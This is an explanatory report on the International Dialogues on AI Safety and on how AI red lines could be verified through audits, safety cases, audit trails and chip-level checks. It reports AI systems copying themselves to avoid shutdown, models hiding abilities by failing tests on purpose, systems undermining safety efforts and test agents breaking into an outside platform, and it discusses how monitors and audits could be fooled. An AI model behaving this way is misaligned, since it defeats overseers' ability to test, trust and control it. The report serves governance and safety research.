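# What the International Dialogues on AI Safety said about verifying AI red lines

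## The dialogues, their statements, and what verification, audit and inspection mean

The International Dialogues on AI Safety (IDAIS) are a series of private meetings at which senior AI scientists from China and the West discuss the most severe risks of AI and sign a joint statement. Yoshua Bengio, Andrew Yao, Stuart Russell and Ya-Qin Zhang started the series in October 2023. Bengio, of the Université de Montréal, and Yao, of Tsinghua University in Beijing, both hold the Turing Award, the highest prize in computing. Russell is a professor of computer science at the University of California, Berkeley. Zhang, a former president of the Chinese internet company Baidu, is the founding dean of Tsinghua's Institute for AI Industry Research.

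The Safe AI Forum, a non-profit, organises the meetings. It began in 2023 as a project of FAR.AI, an AI safety research group, and had become independent by May 2025, according to *Safe AI Forum Spins Out From FAR.AI* (2025). The Forum takes no money from corporate AI labs. Charitable foundations cover at least part of the cost. The Packard Foundation's grant record, *SAFE Artificial Intelligence Forum Institute*, shows $300,000 for the dialogues in 2025 and $150,000 in 2026.

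The group has met five times, by the count in Tsinghua University's *Tsinghua experts and global AI leaders sign the IDAIS London Declaration* (2026):

- Oxford, October 2023: participants recommended national registration of models, audits, and "red lines", things an AI system must never do or be able to do.
- Beijing, March 2024: they proposed five red lines, one of them against AI systems that copy themselves without human approval.
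- Venice, September 2024: they called for research into ways of checking that safety claims are true.
- Shanghai, July 2025: they took up AI systems that deceive the people who build them.
- London, April 2026: they turned to cyberattacks and biological attacks that AI puts within reach of terrorists and other non-state actors.

The London statement is the newest, and Tsinghua University's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:防范人工智能驱动的攻击行为对社会造成大范围危害* (2026) prints it in Chinese and English.

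A red line is of little use if nobody can find out whether a system has crossed it. Suppose a company says that its new model cannot copy itself, and its government repeats this to a rival government, which is deciding whether to restrain its own AI companies. This raises the questions of who checks the company and who checks its government.

### Who signed in 2024, and what a signature commits

The Beijing and Venice statements of 2024 bear most directly on that question. The four founders signed both. The other Western signatories of both included the Turing Award winner Geoffrey Hinton and the legal scholar Gillian Hadfield. The other Chinese signatories included Xue Lan, who directs Tsinghua's institute for the international governance of AI, and Fu Ying, a former vice foreign minister.

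People from AI companies signed too. Zhang Peng, the chief executive of Zhipu AI, and Li Hang, head of research at ByteDance, signed the Beijing statement. Zhipu's chief scientist, Tang Jie, signed in Venice, as did Sam Bowman of the American developer Anthropic. A few signatories held public posts. Kwok-Yan Lam, who signed both statements, was executive director of Singapore's AI Safety Institute, and Ong Chen Hui, who signed in Venice, was an assistant chief executive of Singapore's Infocomm and Media Development Authority.

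The statements are not official. Guest, Aird and Heide (2023), in *International AI safety dialogues*, modelled such meetings on "track II" diplomacy, in which participants may have links to their governments but speak in a personal capacity. Heide co-founded the Safe AI Forum, and the paper came out on 31 October 2023, the day of the press release about the first dialogue, so it is probably a fair guide to what the organisers intended. They also advised organisers to make sure that participants understood the limits of each other's influence, because trust would otherwise suffer if a participant's institution did the opposite of what that participant had said.

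The wording of the statements fits this, since almost every recommendation is about what states or developers should do. Where the signatories write "we should", as in the recommendation to register models and training runs in IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on Red Lines in Artificial Intelligence* (2024), the "we" has to mean governments, because the signatories can't set up a national register themselves. So when Zhang Peng signed a statement that no AI system should be able to copy itself without human approval, Zhipu AI did not agree to let anyone test its models, and the Chinese government did not take on a duty to share the results of such tests with the US government.

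Guest and his co-authors expected participants from Chinese institutions to have closer government connections, on average, than their American counterparts, and thought this might limit what the Chinese participants could say and affect how others heard them. A September 2024 New York Times report, which Portside's *Sunday Science* republished, noted that some of the Chinese institutions with scientists at Venice receive state funding and advise the government. If that is right, a Chinese signature may be some evidence of what Beijing is willing to tolerate, but it is not a government commitment.

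According to *Scientists Call For International Cooperation on AI Red Lines* (2024), the organisers' own account, the scientists presented their red lines to senior Chinese officials and company heads on the second day in Beijing, and the officials "expressed enthusiasm". The account doesn't include the officials' names or any objections they may have had. A Financial Times reporter, quoted in Slashdot's *Chinese and Western Scientists Identify 'Red Lines' on AI Risks*, took the officials' presence as a signal of "tacit official endorsement". In Venice the scientists presented their statement to a group of policy experts that included Mary Robinson, the former president of Ireland.

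In 2025, access extended to more senior officials. Concordia AI's *Special Edition* (2025) recounts that, around the time of the Shanghai dialogue, Hinton and Yao met Chen Jining, the city's party secretary and one of the 24 members of the Politburo, and Hinton separately met a vice minister of science and technology. The official summaries of both meetings leave out which AI risks they discussed.

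Ya-Qin Zhang made the strongest claim about the dialogues' influence. In *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks* (2024), the organisers' announcement of the Venice statement, he said that many governments, including China's, had used the results of the dialogues as a "critical and credible source of references" in forming policies and regulations. Zhang is a founder of the series, he was speaking in its own press release, and he named no law or rule that drew on a statement. His remark is decent evidence that officials read the texts, but it does not establish whether any government accepted a particular recommendation, least of all one about checking.

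In *AI Safety Is A Global Public Good*, Gardels compares IDAIS with the Pugwash Conferences, which began in 1957 when about thirty scientists from East and West met in Nova Scotia to discuss nuclear weapons. He credits them with influencing several arms-control agreements, including the Partial Test Ban Treaty and the Non-Proliferation Treaty. Gardels co-founded the institute that hosted the Venice meeting, so he has a stake in the comparison. Even in his account, the scientists did preparatory work and states signed the treaties. IDAIS is at the preparatory stage.

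### Who checks which claim

"Verification" means checking whether a claim by a developer or a state is true, using evidence the checker can trust. If the company in the example hands over a test log showing that the model tried and failed to copy itself, the log is evidence only for someone who has reason to believe that it is complete and that it records tests of the model on sale.

Engineers use "verification" more narrowly. Singapore AISI's *The 2026 Singapore Consensus on Global AI Safety Research Priorities* (2026) describes it in a chapter heading as "Assessing if the system works as specified". A company can do that alone, against a specification it wrote itself. The result may be sound, but an outsider who distrusts the company learns nothing from it.

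The example contains two claims, each made to a different audience. The first is the company telling its own government that the model cannot copy itself. Checking what a company says about its own models is called developer verification, and it is usually done by the company's own government or an auditor working for that government. A government that has passed the right laws can demand access to the model, question the engineers, delay the release and punish a false answer.

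The government then tells its rival the same thing. Checking that claim is state-to-state verification, in which another state or an international body examines what a state has said or promised. The rival has none of those legal powers and sees only what the first government agrees to show. It also has more to doubt. The company may have fooled its regulator, or the regulator may have found a problem and kept quiet because the model is valuable to the country. The model that passed the test may not be the one now running in the data centre, or a second, undisclosed laboratory may have built another model.

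The first government could forward its auditor's report, but that helps only if the rival believes an auditor the first government chose. Even an honest domestic check can therefore give the rival little more assurance than it had before.

Secrecy also makes verification harder, especially between states. The most direct way to test a claim about a model is to have its weights, the numbers that training produces and that make up the finished model. A company may risk sharing them with its own regulator, but it is unlikely to share them with a foreign power, whose testers could keep the weights and so acquire the model. In *Safety of AI needs proof, not promises*, a commentary on Tsinghua's website, Dong calls on scientists in China, the United States and elsewhere to develop independent checks that expose neither model weights nor trade secrets. IDAIS's *Consensus Statement on AI Safety as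 a Global Public Good* (2024), signed in Venice, similarly asks for techniques to verify claims made by developers "and potentially other states", wording that is more tentative about checking states than developers.

Audits and on-site inspections are two ways of gathering the evidence, and they are often confused. An audit is an examination of claims, records or rules by an independent party, who can be domestic and can work remotely. What auditors examine varies, even between the two 2024 statements. The Venice signatories wanted third parties to audit developers before deployment, with enough access to staff, systems and records to verify the developers' claims. The Beijing signatories wrote of an "international audit" that would determine whether a country's regulations meet global standards. This second kind of audit could be done from abroad by reading the regulations, without examining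 any AI model.

An on-site inspection is a visit by foreign or international inspectors to a data centre, laboratory or factory, under an agreement with the state that sets out what they may see. The International Atomic Energy Agency's visits to nuclear plants are the familiar example. A domestic auditor who spends a month in a company's offices, testing the model on the company's own machines, is still conducting an audit, because the auditor is there under the country's own law.

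In the example, a domestic auditor can tell the first government whether the company's claim is true. International auditors could tell the rival whether the first government has a rule against self-copying models, and perhaps whether it enforces the rule. Inspectors could examine the data centre themselves, though what they could learn there about a model's abilities is a hard technical question.

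### The starting point: Oxford, 2023

The first dialogue met at Ditchley Park, near Oxford, shortly before the British government's AI Safety Summit. Nineteen people signed the statement. *Prominent AI Scientists from China and the West Propose Joint Strategy* (2023), from the Center for Human-Compatible AI (CHAI), reproduces it in English and Chinese. CHAI is Russell's research group at Berkeley and was a partner in the event. The statement is short, and most of its material on checking is in two paragraphs.

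The signatories wrote that governments lacked visibility into emerging risks. They wanted governments to require registration for the creation, sale or use of any model above a certain capability threshold, including open-source copies and derivatives. They also wanted governments to monitor large data centres, track AI incidents, and require the developers of the most advanced models to undergo independent third-party audits of information security and model safety. Developers would have to give the authorities their risk assessments, their risk management policies, and predictions of how their systems would behave in outside evaluations and after release.

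The predictions are especially useful because they also test how well the company understands its model. If the company tells the regulator in advance that its model will fail every attempt to copy itself in a third-party test, and the model then succeeds at one, the regulator learns both that the model is dangerous and that the company doesn't understand what it has built.

The Oxford signatories recommended defining red lines but did not list any. Under their recommendations, if a system crosses a line, its operators must immediately shut down the system and all its copies. Developers must also satisfy regulators that a system will not cross the lines, before deployment in every case and also during training for the most advanced models. This puts the burden of proof on the company, which would have to show, for example, that its model can't copy itself. The Chinese version is slightly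 firmer. The English has developers demonstrating safety "to regulators' satisfaction", while the Chinese has them proving it in order to obtain the regulators' approval, which sounds more like a licence.

All the checking in these recommendations happens within individual countries. The English text introduces registration, monitoring and audits with the words "In domestic regulation". The Chinese text says "in government regulation", which could be read slightly more broadly. But in both versions, governments keep registers and monitor data centres, and companies answer to regulators. No foreign government receives the audit reports, and no international body checks that a government has kept its register honestly.

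The signatories did call for an international coordination process for advanced AI, and they wanted governments to cooperate in building and preserving the capacity to shut systems down. The second request makes practical sense, since a model may have copied itself onto a server abroad, where its home government cannot shut it down. But two governments can agree to help each other in an emergency without either one examining the other's claims. Under the Oxford recommendations, the first government in the example could know a great deal about the company's model, while the rival government would have only the first government's word.

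## The Beijing red lines and what would have to be checked

The Oxford signatories had recommended red lines without naming any. Four months later, in March 2024, the group met in Beijing and named five, in a list that the signatories called "non-exhaustive". According to the text that IDAIS published, no AI system should cross these lines:

- Autonomous replication or improvement: "be able to copy or improve itself without explicit human approval and assistance". The rule covers exact copies and also new systems "of similar or greater abilities".
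- Power seeking: "take actions to unduly increase its power and influence".
- Assisting weapon development: "substantially increase the ability of actors to design weapons of mass destruction". Violations of the biological and chemical weapons conventions fall under the same line.
- Cyberattacks: "be able to autonomously execute cyberattacks" that cause "serious financial losses" or comparable damage.
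- Deception: "be able to consistently cause its designers or regulators to misunderstand" how likely, or how able, it is to cross any of the other four lines.

The signatories worded the red lines on replication, cyberattacks and deception as things no AI system should "be able to" do. A system crosses such a line as soon as it has the ability, even if it never uses it, so a test before release could in principle show whether the system complies. The line on power seeking prohibits actions instead. A model that could take over a company's servers but never tries has not crossed it, so a tester would have to predict the model's behavior or watch it after release. Whether a system crosses the weapons line also depends on who uses it, because the same explanation of how a virus spreads may help a novice a great deal and a virologist not at all.

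Suppose a model is able to carry out a damaging cyberattack, but its developer has trained it to refuse. Under a literal reading, the model has already crossed the cyberattack line. The developer could answer that "AI system" means the model together with its safeguards, and that this combination can't attack anyone. That would no longer be true if someone stole the weights and removed the safeguards. The signatories did not define "system", so a checker would have to decide whether it includes the safeguards.

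The organisers worded their summary on the page *International Dialogues on AI Safety* even more loosely. They wrote of prohibiting systems that "can" seek power, which turns a rule about what systems do into a much stricter one about what they are able to do.

### What would count as a breach

Replication looks like the easiest line to test, because a copy is either running or it isn't. *Large language model-powered AI systems achieve self-replication with no human intervention* (2025) cites the Beijing statement and adopts a literal definition, under which a system replicates if it creates a separate, running copy of itself that has the same functions, with no human assistance. *Frontier AI systems have surpassed the self-replicating red line* (2024) had already reported that two systems had crossed the line, one built on Meta's Llama 3.1 and the other on Alibaba's Qwen 2.5. Some systems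 used the ability to avoid shutdown.

OpenAI and Google had rated their own flagship models at the lowest risk level for self-replication. The researchers said they had followed the companies' methodology, but they found the ability in smaller and weaker models. One possible explanation is the size of the task, since copying files to another machine and starting them is much easier than renting a server, paying for it and continuing to run there. Another is access to the model's files. The files of an open-weight model like Llama can be on the same machine that runs it, while OpenAI keeps the weights of its flagship models private. If access explains the gap, a checker has to examine the company's security as well as its model.

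The phrase "approval and assistance" is also ambiguous, because the rule could require both or just one. A model that copies itself on an engineer's order, with no further help, breaks the rule only if both are required. That stricter reading makes more sense for a rule about ability, since a model that can copy itself unaided on command has the skill to do so without the command.

Self-improvement is harder to check. *AI Researchers' Views on Automating AI R&D and Intelligence Explosions* (2026) reports interviews in which researchers were divided over red lines for autonomous AI research. One participant, a former researcher at a leading lab, called red lines "the dumbest possible supervisor but the most trustworthy". Even supporters thought it would be hard to measure something as abstract as "autonomous self-improvement", which might include ordinary compiler optimisation, where software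 makes other software run faster. Another participant pointed out that the more concrete a red line becomes, the further it drifts from the danger that prompted it.

*Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations for Artificial Intelligence* (2025) attempts a concrete version, in which AI research by AI speeds up the field by y percent and the likelihood of losing control rises by z percent. It leaves both values unspecified. Somebody has to choose y, and z depends on a probability that nobody can observe directly. The paper also recommends setting a threshold for self-replication several levels before the red line, to leave a margin of safety.

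Evidence of power seeking would be a record of the passwords, money, computing capacity and permissions an agent acquired. But an agent that manages a company's servers needs administrator rights, and buying more capacity may be its job. Whether it acquired power "unduly" depends on its instructions, so a checker would need the instructions and the permissions along with the log. "Influence" is harder to judge, because a popular chatbot gains influence simply by having users. Concordia AI reported that Shanghai AI Laboratory had evaluated 18 models in 2025 against red lines and early-warning indicators, under a framework that Concordia had helped to write. The framework covers cyberattacks, biological and chemical risks, self-replication, strategic deception and several other dangers, but not power seeking, at least under that name.

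The natural test for the weapons line is an "uplift study", which The Decoder describes as examining whether AI makes malicious users significantly more effective. Researchers could give one group of novices the model and another group only the internet, then compare how they do on a harmless stand-in for a weapons task. Suppose 2 in 100 succeed without the model and 6 in 100 succeed with it. The model has tripled the success rate, but 94 in 100 still fail, so it is unclear whether it has helped "substantially". The result also depends on what the second group is allowed to use. If they can use last year's models, each new release may add only a little, even if ten releases together add a lot. The reference to the weapons conventions also needs interpreting, because those treaties bind states. Presumably the signatories meant that an AI system must not do what the treaties forbid states to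 do.

"Serious financial losses" suggests a sum of money, but the signatories named none. A test on a closed practice network causes no losses, so testers would have to estimate what the same attack would cost a real bank. They would also have to decide how much human involvement stops an attack from being autonomous. A model that coaches an unskilled person through an attack probably doesn't cross the line, since the person carries it out. The Beijing signatories covered help with weapons of mass destruction but not help with cyberattacks. The London signatories had a similar worry in 2026, when, as Tsinghua University reported, they expected non-state actors with minimal technical capacity to gain some state-level cyberattack capabilities within a year.

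Choosing the missing numbers is partly political. Dong thinks it would be naive to expect verification to remove politics from technology completely, and then mentions where the red lines are placed and where the test data come from.

### Why deception comes first

A tester would have to deal with the deception line first, although it is last on the list, because all the tests above depend on the model trying. A model that recognises a test can fail on purpose or behave well until the test is over.

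Suppose there is a 20 percent chance that a new model can copy itself, and that a test detects this ability in 95 percent of the models that have it and don't hide it. If no model hides the ability, a test that finds nothing lowers the chance to about 1 percent. Now suppose that any model with the ability would recognise the test and deliberately fail it every time. If the test finds nothing, the chance is still 20 percent, so the regulator has learned nothing from the test but may well believe it has. The same problem applies to tests of cyberattack skills or weapons knowledge.

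The word "consistently" is vague but useful here, because the chance of catching a model that hides its ability depends on how often it does so. If the tests are independent, ten of them will almost certainly expose a model that hides its ability half the time, but one that hides it 99% of the time has about a 90% chance of going undetected in all ten. "Consistently" should therefore also be defined by a number, which should depend on how often regulators can test.

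Testing for deception has the same problem, since a model that is good at deceiving will also look honest in a test of honesty. Testers need evidence that the model doesn't control, such as its internal activity or its behavior when nothing indicates that it is being tested. *Intolerable Risk Threshold Recommendations* has a separate threshold for deceiving evaluations, and leaves other kinds of deception, such as spreading lasting false beliefs among the public, for later thresholds. The Beijing signatories drew a similarly narrow line, which a chatbot that lies to a customer about a refund doesn't cross.

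The red line on deception applies to AI systems that mislead their designers or regulators, so a company that lies to its regulator about a model that is not deceptive does not cross it. A rival government also has to worry about companies and governments lying, and would need some other protection against that.

### From registration to market access

The signatories followed the list with a "roadmap to red line enforcement". It begins, as in Oxford, with domestic registration, now explicitly covering training runs as well as models. The thresholds could be set by capability or by compute, the amount of calculation used in training. The register should also help a government stop dangerous models from spreading or running.

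A regulator can estimate compute before training starts, from the number of chips and the planned duration, but it can measure capability only once there is a model to test. The signatories didn't set a threshold for either. The only figure in their statement is a target of spending at least a third of AI research budgets on safety. If a government set the compute threshold at the level of the leading models, its register would leave out smaller models like the two in the 2024 replication paper.

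National regulators would then adopt "globally aligned requirements" against crossing the lines. The signatories did not say who would write the global standard, but they called for multilateral institutions with enforcement mechanisms and may have expected those institutions to write it.

Access to global markets would depend on "domestic regulations meeting these global standards as determined by an international audit". The auditors would judge a country's regulations, or at most how its regulator applies them. Nobody from abroad would test a model or enter a laboratory. The Beijing text does not include the third-party audits of developers that CHAI recorded in the Oxford statement.

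The signatories expected the market condition to work, "effectively preventing development and deployment of systems that breach red lines". That seems too optimistic. Losing foreign customers would hurt a company that sells abroad, but it would do little to a military programme, or to a laboratory whose government keeps the best models for itself. A country with excellent laws but a regulator reluctant to enforce them might also pass the audit.

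Finally, the burden of proof is on developers, who must "convincingly demonstrate" that their systems will not cross the lines. The signatories gave rigorous empirical evaluations, quantitative guarantees and mathematical proofs as examples of how to do this. Empirical evaluations are tests that can establish that a model has an ability, but when they find nothing, the testers may not have tried hard enough. A quantitative guarantee would be a bound, such as a chance below one in a million per year that a system copies itself, and the developer would have to justify the number.

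A proof is the strongest kind of evidence, but it applies to the fewest claims. A developer might prove that a program can't send data outside a certain network, but it can't prove that a model will never "unduly" increase its influence until someone defines "unduly" mathematically. Shanghai AI Laboratory's formal verification project, which Concordia AI described in 2025, focuses on the code that AI agents write. This code is easier to verify than the agent itself.

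The signatories didn't say whom the developer must convince. It would probably be a domestic regulator, and nothing in the text requires that regulator to share the evidence with another government. The words "verification" and "inspection" don't appear in the statement, despite its discussion of enforcement.

The signatories recognized that the red lines could not yet serve as tests. They wanted methods for applying the lines to be developed before there was a meaningful risk of a system crossing one. If the 2024 replication paper is right, two systems crossed one within nine months of the statement.

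### Shanghai: red lines that someone can verify

In Venice that September, the scientists called for research into verification. Their July 2025 Shanghai statement, according to the organisers' summary, calls for "Global Verifiable Red Lines" on actions that AI must never take, with an international body to coordinate standards and verification. It also calls for mandatory safety evaluations and for monitoring before and after deployment. Concordia AI, whose chief executive signed the statement, describes the lines as "behavioral".

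Rules about actions are a little easier to check because actions leave traces, and monitoring after release would record some of them. But checking actions can also mean finding a breach too late, such as after a model has copied itself onto foreign servers. A test of whether the model was able to do this would have come earlier. The word "unduly" is also too vague for a line that has to be verifiable, so anyone drafting the rules would have to replace the word or drop the line.

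Neither account of the statement mentions a threshold, a test or any powers for the new body. "Coordinate" could mean as little as publishing common test methods, and it is unclear whether the body could send anyone to a laboratory. The signatories also wrote that some existing systems showed the "capability and propensity" to undermine their creators' safety efforts. That falls short of consistently fooling regulators, but it makes a clean test result less reliable.

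The World AI Conference, an official Chinese event, opened in Shanghai the day after the dialogue ended and issued an action plan that included shared platforms for "mutually recognized" safety testing. To accept each other's results, two states would first have to agree on what the tests measure, and that agreement would be progress on the Beijing lines. Concordia AI found it unclear how the plan would be carried out, since no government body had publicly taken responsibility for it.

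### The Global Call and its deadline

In September 2025 a much larger group made the demand at the UN General Assembly in the *Global Call for AI Red Lines*, a civil society petition for an international agreement on "clear and verifiable red lines". Semafor's *World leaders demand consensus on AI safety in open letter* (2025) counted more than 200 signatories at the launch, and the number has since passed 300. All four founders of IDAIS signed, as did Z.ai (also known as Zhipu AI), this time as an organisation.

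The campaign does not endorse a particular list. The French edition of its site, *Appel mondial à établir des lignes rouges pour l’IA*, gives examples, which the organisers divide into limits on how people use AI and limits on "behaviors", meaning what AI systems can do. If the Shanghai signatories used "behavioral" in that sense, their lines may be about ability after all. One example adapts the Beijing rule on replication. It drops the ambiguous term "assistance", but it forbids systems from "significantly" improving themselves, and "significantly" is also ambiguous.

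The campaign's organisers suggest an international body, modelled on the International Atomic Energy Agency, that could verify whether AI systems "from any company or country" comply. This would go well beyond the auditing proposed in Beijing, because the body would examine the AI systems themselves rather than regulations.

Companies have meanwhile set their own thresholds. *Open Problems in AI Risk Modeling* (2026) traces these to the 2024 AI summit in Seoul, where 16 developers signed safety commitments; companies have since published frameworks that tie capability levels to required safeguards or pauses. Their definitions differ, and the campaign's organisers want governments to harmonise and strengthen them.

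The Call sets a deadline of the end of 2026 for governments to reach a political agreement on red lines, which should by then be operational and robustly enforced. The organisers suggest a more modest route, either a General Assembly resolution inviting negotiations or a ministerial statement launching them. Even if everything had gone to plan, the lines might still have been under negotiation in 2027.

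Over six months the campaign held six workshops in five countries, where the same six areas of concern kept coming up, including loss of control, cyberattacks and help with weapons of mass destruction. This suggests agreement on the topics, but the hard part is agreeing on the wording. In March 2026 Saad Siddiqui of the Safe AI Forum told the Center for Global AI Innovative Governance (2026) that enthusiasm for AI safety summits had faded, though verification had become a key issue.

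Governments have mostly been setting up places to talk. In May, Donald Trump and Xi Jinping agreed to open official talks on AI, the first since May 2024. In early September, *中美应共同推进人工智能安全建设* (Xiao, 2026) still described them as forthcoming. The UN's Global Dialogue on AI Governance, which the campaign had hoped would produce a list of verifiable red lines, met in Geneva in July. Ten days later, Xi opened that year's World AI Conference and backed a new World AI Cooperation Organization (ICT4Peace, 2026). The Chinese Ministry of Foreign Affairs listed representatives of 29 countries at the organization's founding. The ministry gave the organization's aims as cooperation, governance and the "beneficial, safe and fair" development of AI, which are too general to commit anyone to checks.

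The United States and China already share one red line on how AI is used. In 2024 their leaders agreed that humans, not AI, should control nuclear weapons. Checking this would mean looking inside nuclear command systems, which neither side is likely to allow. As of 5 December 2026, governments do not appear to have reached the agreement that the Call demanded by the end of the year. The most they could plausibly do in the remaining weeks is decide to start negotiating.

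## The Venice call for verification research

According to *Scientists Call for Global AI Safety Preparedness to Avert Catastrophic Risks*, the Venice meeting of September 2024 focused on how to enforce the red lines from Beijing. The signatories proposed three "processes":

- Emergency preparedness agreements: national AI safety authorities would meet in a new international body. They would commit to registering models, reporting incidents, and preparing contingency plans and "tripwires", warning signs that trigger a response.
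- A safety assurance framework: developers would have to make the case that a powerful model is safe before deploying it, and independent auditors would examine that case.
- Independent safety and verification research: governments and philanthropists would fund work on techniques for checking whether safety claims are true.

The international body, the framework and the research all involve verification. The signatories wrote that the body "would ensure" that states adopt the basic measures, which would require checking whether they had. It could later use verification methods, which the research would supply, to enforce each country's version of the framework, with market access as an incentive.

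### Developers first, other states last

Developers must first show their own country's authorities that their systems will not cross red lines such as the Beijing ones. How much they have to show depends on early-warning thresholds, which are levels of capability at which a model may be close to crossing a red line.

A regulator applying the rule against self-copying might divide the task into five steps: finding the model's own files, renting a server, moving the files, starting the copy and keeping it running. A model that completes three of these unaided might cross the threshold, although it can't yet copy itself. Models below the threshold need only limited testing, so one that hides its ability would escape the stricter checks. The signatories wrote that testing gives only a "coarse-grained understanding" of a model.

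Above the threshold, the developer submits a safety case, which is a structured argument, supported by evidence, that the system is safe enough to train or deploy. The signatories wanted the argument to be quantitative. A developer might estimate a 1 in 100 chance that the model tries to copy itself in a given year, a 1 in 1,000 chance that its files get past the network controls, and a 1 in 10 chance that the monitoring system misses this. Multiplying the three gives one in a million. But this is valid only if the failures are independent, and a model that can defeat the network controls may well be able to evade the monitoring system too.

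Third-party auditors with access to the developer's "staff, systems and records" could check such claims by asking engineers whether anyone ever switches the monitor off, trying to send a large file out through the network, and reading the logs of earlier attempts. States could also require independent experts to approve the safety case before further training or deployment. After release, automated checks would test whether the assumptions in the safety case still hold.

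New verification methods would then let states "credibly check" a developer's test results and whether the promised safeguards are in place. The signatories did not say whether the developer must be based in the state doing the checking. If it doesn't have to be, the Chinese government could check an American company's results, and checking developers would be harder to distinguish from checking states.

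The last step is for states to verify each other's claims, including that they follow their safety frameworks and that their declarations of significant training runs are true. The wording weakens along the way, in the official English and in the official Chinese translation:

| Who checks what | English | Chinese |
|---|---|---|
| Domestic authorities check that a system will not cross a red line | developers "must demonstrate" this | 必须 (must) |
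| Third parties audit a developer before deployment | states "should mandate" this | 应 (should) |
| Independent experts approve a safety case | states "could require" this | 可 (may) |
| States check a developer's results and safeguards | methods "would allow" this | 将允许 (will allow) |
| States check other states' claims | in the future, methods "may also allow" this | 还可能允许 (may also allow) |

"May" could express doubt about the technology or about whether states would ever agree to use it. The last step also has a gap, because if a state declares two large training runs, a rival could confirm that both took place as described and still miss a third. *Verifying International Agreements on AI* (Baker, Kulp and colleagues, 2025) distinguishes between checking that declared uses of AI chips follow the rules and checking that there are no undeclared uses. The Venice signatories mentioned only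 the declarations.

### The English, Chinese and Noema texts

Gardels wrote that he was reporting the recommendations in full, but the version in Noema, the magazine he edits, differs from the official English text. In Noema, the international body would help with the "eventual auditing" of safety regulations, while the official text omits "eventual". The funding target is a third of AI research and development in Noema and "a significant fraction" in the official text. Noema describes a safety case as a transparent demonstration that the probability of harm is low, whereas the official text describes it as a quantitative analysis "that would convince the scientific community". The official wording is firmer on auditing but vaguer on funding. Gardels may have been working from an earlier draft.

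Tsinghua AIR's *Yoshua Bengio、姚期智、张亚勤:AI安全是“全球公共产品”,全球合作刻不容缓* (2024) prints the official Chinese translation beside the English. The translation matches the official English on auditing and money, but it uses two words where the English uses only "audit". It uses 审核, roughly "review", for the auditing of regulations, and 审计, the usual word for a financial audit, for the auditing of developers.

The Chinese translation omits "potentially" before "other states" in its summary of the third process, but includes it in the detailed section. A reader who sees only the summary will think that the research should let states confirm the claims of both developers and other states.

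The translators mostly rendered "verification" as 验证, which engineers also use for validating a design. Chinese arms-control texts, including the Chinese version of the Chemical Weapons Convention, normally use 核查. The translators' choice is only weak evidence that the Chinese signatories had a different position, because much of the passage concerns technical research, for which 验证 is a natural word.

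### Audits, and what auditors could see in 2026

The signatories named three kinds of method that could eventually make verification "comprehensive": independent audits, software such as audit trails, and hardware-enabled mechanisms, which are functions built into AI chips that report or limit how the chips are used. The UN Scientific Advisory Board's *Verification of Frontier AI* (2025), a brief informed by a roundtable that included Russell, lists the same three and adds whistleblower protection.

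Auditors can examine things that are hard to measure, such as whether a company's staff take alarms seriously. But a company can coach its staff, withhold a record or offer a weaker model for testing. Until recently, outside testers also often saw only the finished model, shortly before release. In July 2026, OpenAI agents under test broke into Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models. Apollo Research's *Embedded Evaluators are necessary for meaningful external testing* (2026) argues that testing the finished model could not have caught this, because the problem arose much earlier in development. The Venice signatories wanted "pre-deployment" audits, which may also come too late if a model can do damage while still inside the company.

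Auditors gained much more access in 2026. Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI gave METR, a non-profit evaluator, access to their most capable internal models, including the models' raw written reasoning, for its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026). In September, company leaders promised to give evaluators employee-like access, and in October Anthropic announced in *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) that a METR team had begun to receive it. Six METR employees work in Anthropic's offices with company equipment, according to EconoTimes' *Anthropic Gives Six METR Employees Access to Internal AI Tools* (2026). Anthropic can't veto their findings but can require redactions.

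METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026) shows how much those redactions matter. METR freely published its main conclusions about risk, but Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR had found most informative, on the grounds that it could help other AI developers. METR was allowed to disclose this and describe the important gaps, so readers know roughly what is missing but have to trust METR's judgement of it. METR wrote that much of the redacted evidence had several plausible interpretations. This is a problem for the Venice definition of a safety case, because evidence that scientists can't see is unlikely to convince the scientific community.

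OpenAI signed agreements with four assessors in November. Apollo Research's *A Pilot Towards Embedded Evaluations* (2026) reports that six Apollo staff will spend four months at the company, with limited access and the right to explain publicly what limited their work. Transluce's *Announcing an Embedded Assessment Pilot with OpenAI* describes a six-week review of the company's own alignment tests. Mowshowitz (2026), in *OpenAI Somewhat Embeds Good Evaluators*, welcomed the agreements but argued that they fell short of the employee-level access that Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, had pledged. His criticism is reasonable, and the visits are also short. GovAI's *Embedded Assessments for Frontier AI* had recommended continuous assessments with detailed reports at least every quarter.

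These arrangements are voluntary, but Illinois will require large frontier developers to undergo annual independent audits from 2028, according to *Illinois Raises the Bar on Frontier AI* (2026), by the law firm Morrison Foerster. That is close to what the Venice signatories asked of states, but it is still a domestic requirement. A Chinese official can read METR's report on Anthropic, but not the redacted parts.

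### Audit trails and chips

A good audit trail is a record that the developer can't easily falsify. A developer could save its model at intervals during training and give the checker a cryptographic commitment to each saved version, which is a short code that reveals nothing about the version but no longer matches if anyone changes it. The checker could later pick random segments of the training and rerun them on trusted computers. If the declared data and code don't approximately reproduce the next saved version, something in the record is wrong.

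If a training run has 1,000 segments and the developer has faked 50, rerunning 60 at random would include at least one fake about 96 percent of the time. This helps only if a fake fails the rerun, and Baker and colleagues warn that a developer might "spoof" results it never computed. Even an honest trail covers only the training that the developer recorded, so it won't show a second model trained secretly elsewhere.

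Hardware could help to find the second model. An AI chip might start only with approved software and sign a certificate stating which program it ran on which data. Devices outside the chip could measure its power use or record the traffic between chips. Suppose the power readings from a data centre imply a million chip-hours of work in a month, and the declared projects account for 700,000. The owner would then have to explain the other 300,000. It could blame inefficient software, so the checker also needs a good estimate of how fast the declared work should have run.

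Power readings can suggest that someone trained a large model, but finding out whether the model can copy itself still requires testing it.

A state determined to cheat could attack the chip's security features. Baker and colleagues cite a graduate student who used a laptop to break a certified Intel security component in 2020. The chip's designer could also build in a secret way around the checks. Baker and colleagues estimate that replacing insecure chips with four million new ones at $30,000 each would cost $120 billion. The state could instead avoid the monitored chips by renting computing capacity in another country or building a hidden data centre. To make hiding harder, checkers could track random samples of chips from manufacture to destruction.

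Experts disagree widely about whether hardware verification can work between states. The UN Scientific Advisory Board reports estimates ranging from two years and tens of millions of dollars to "total impossibility".

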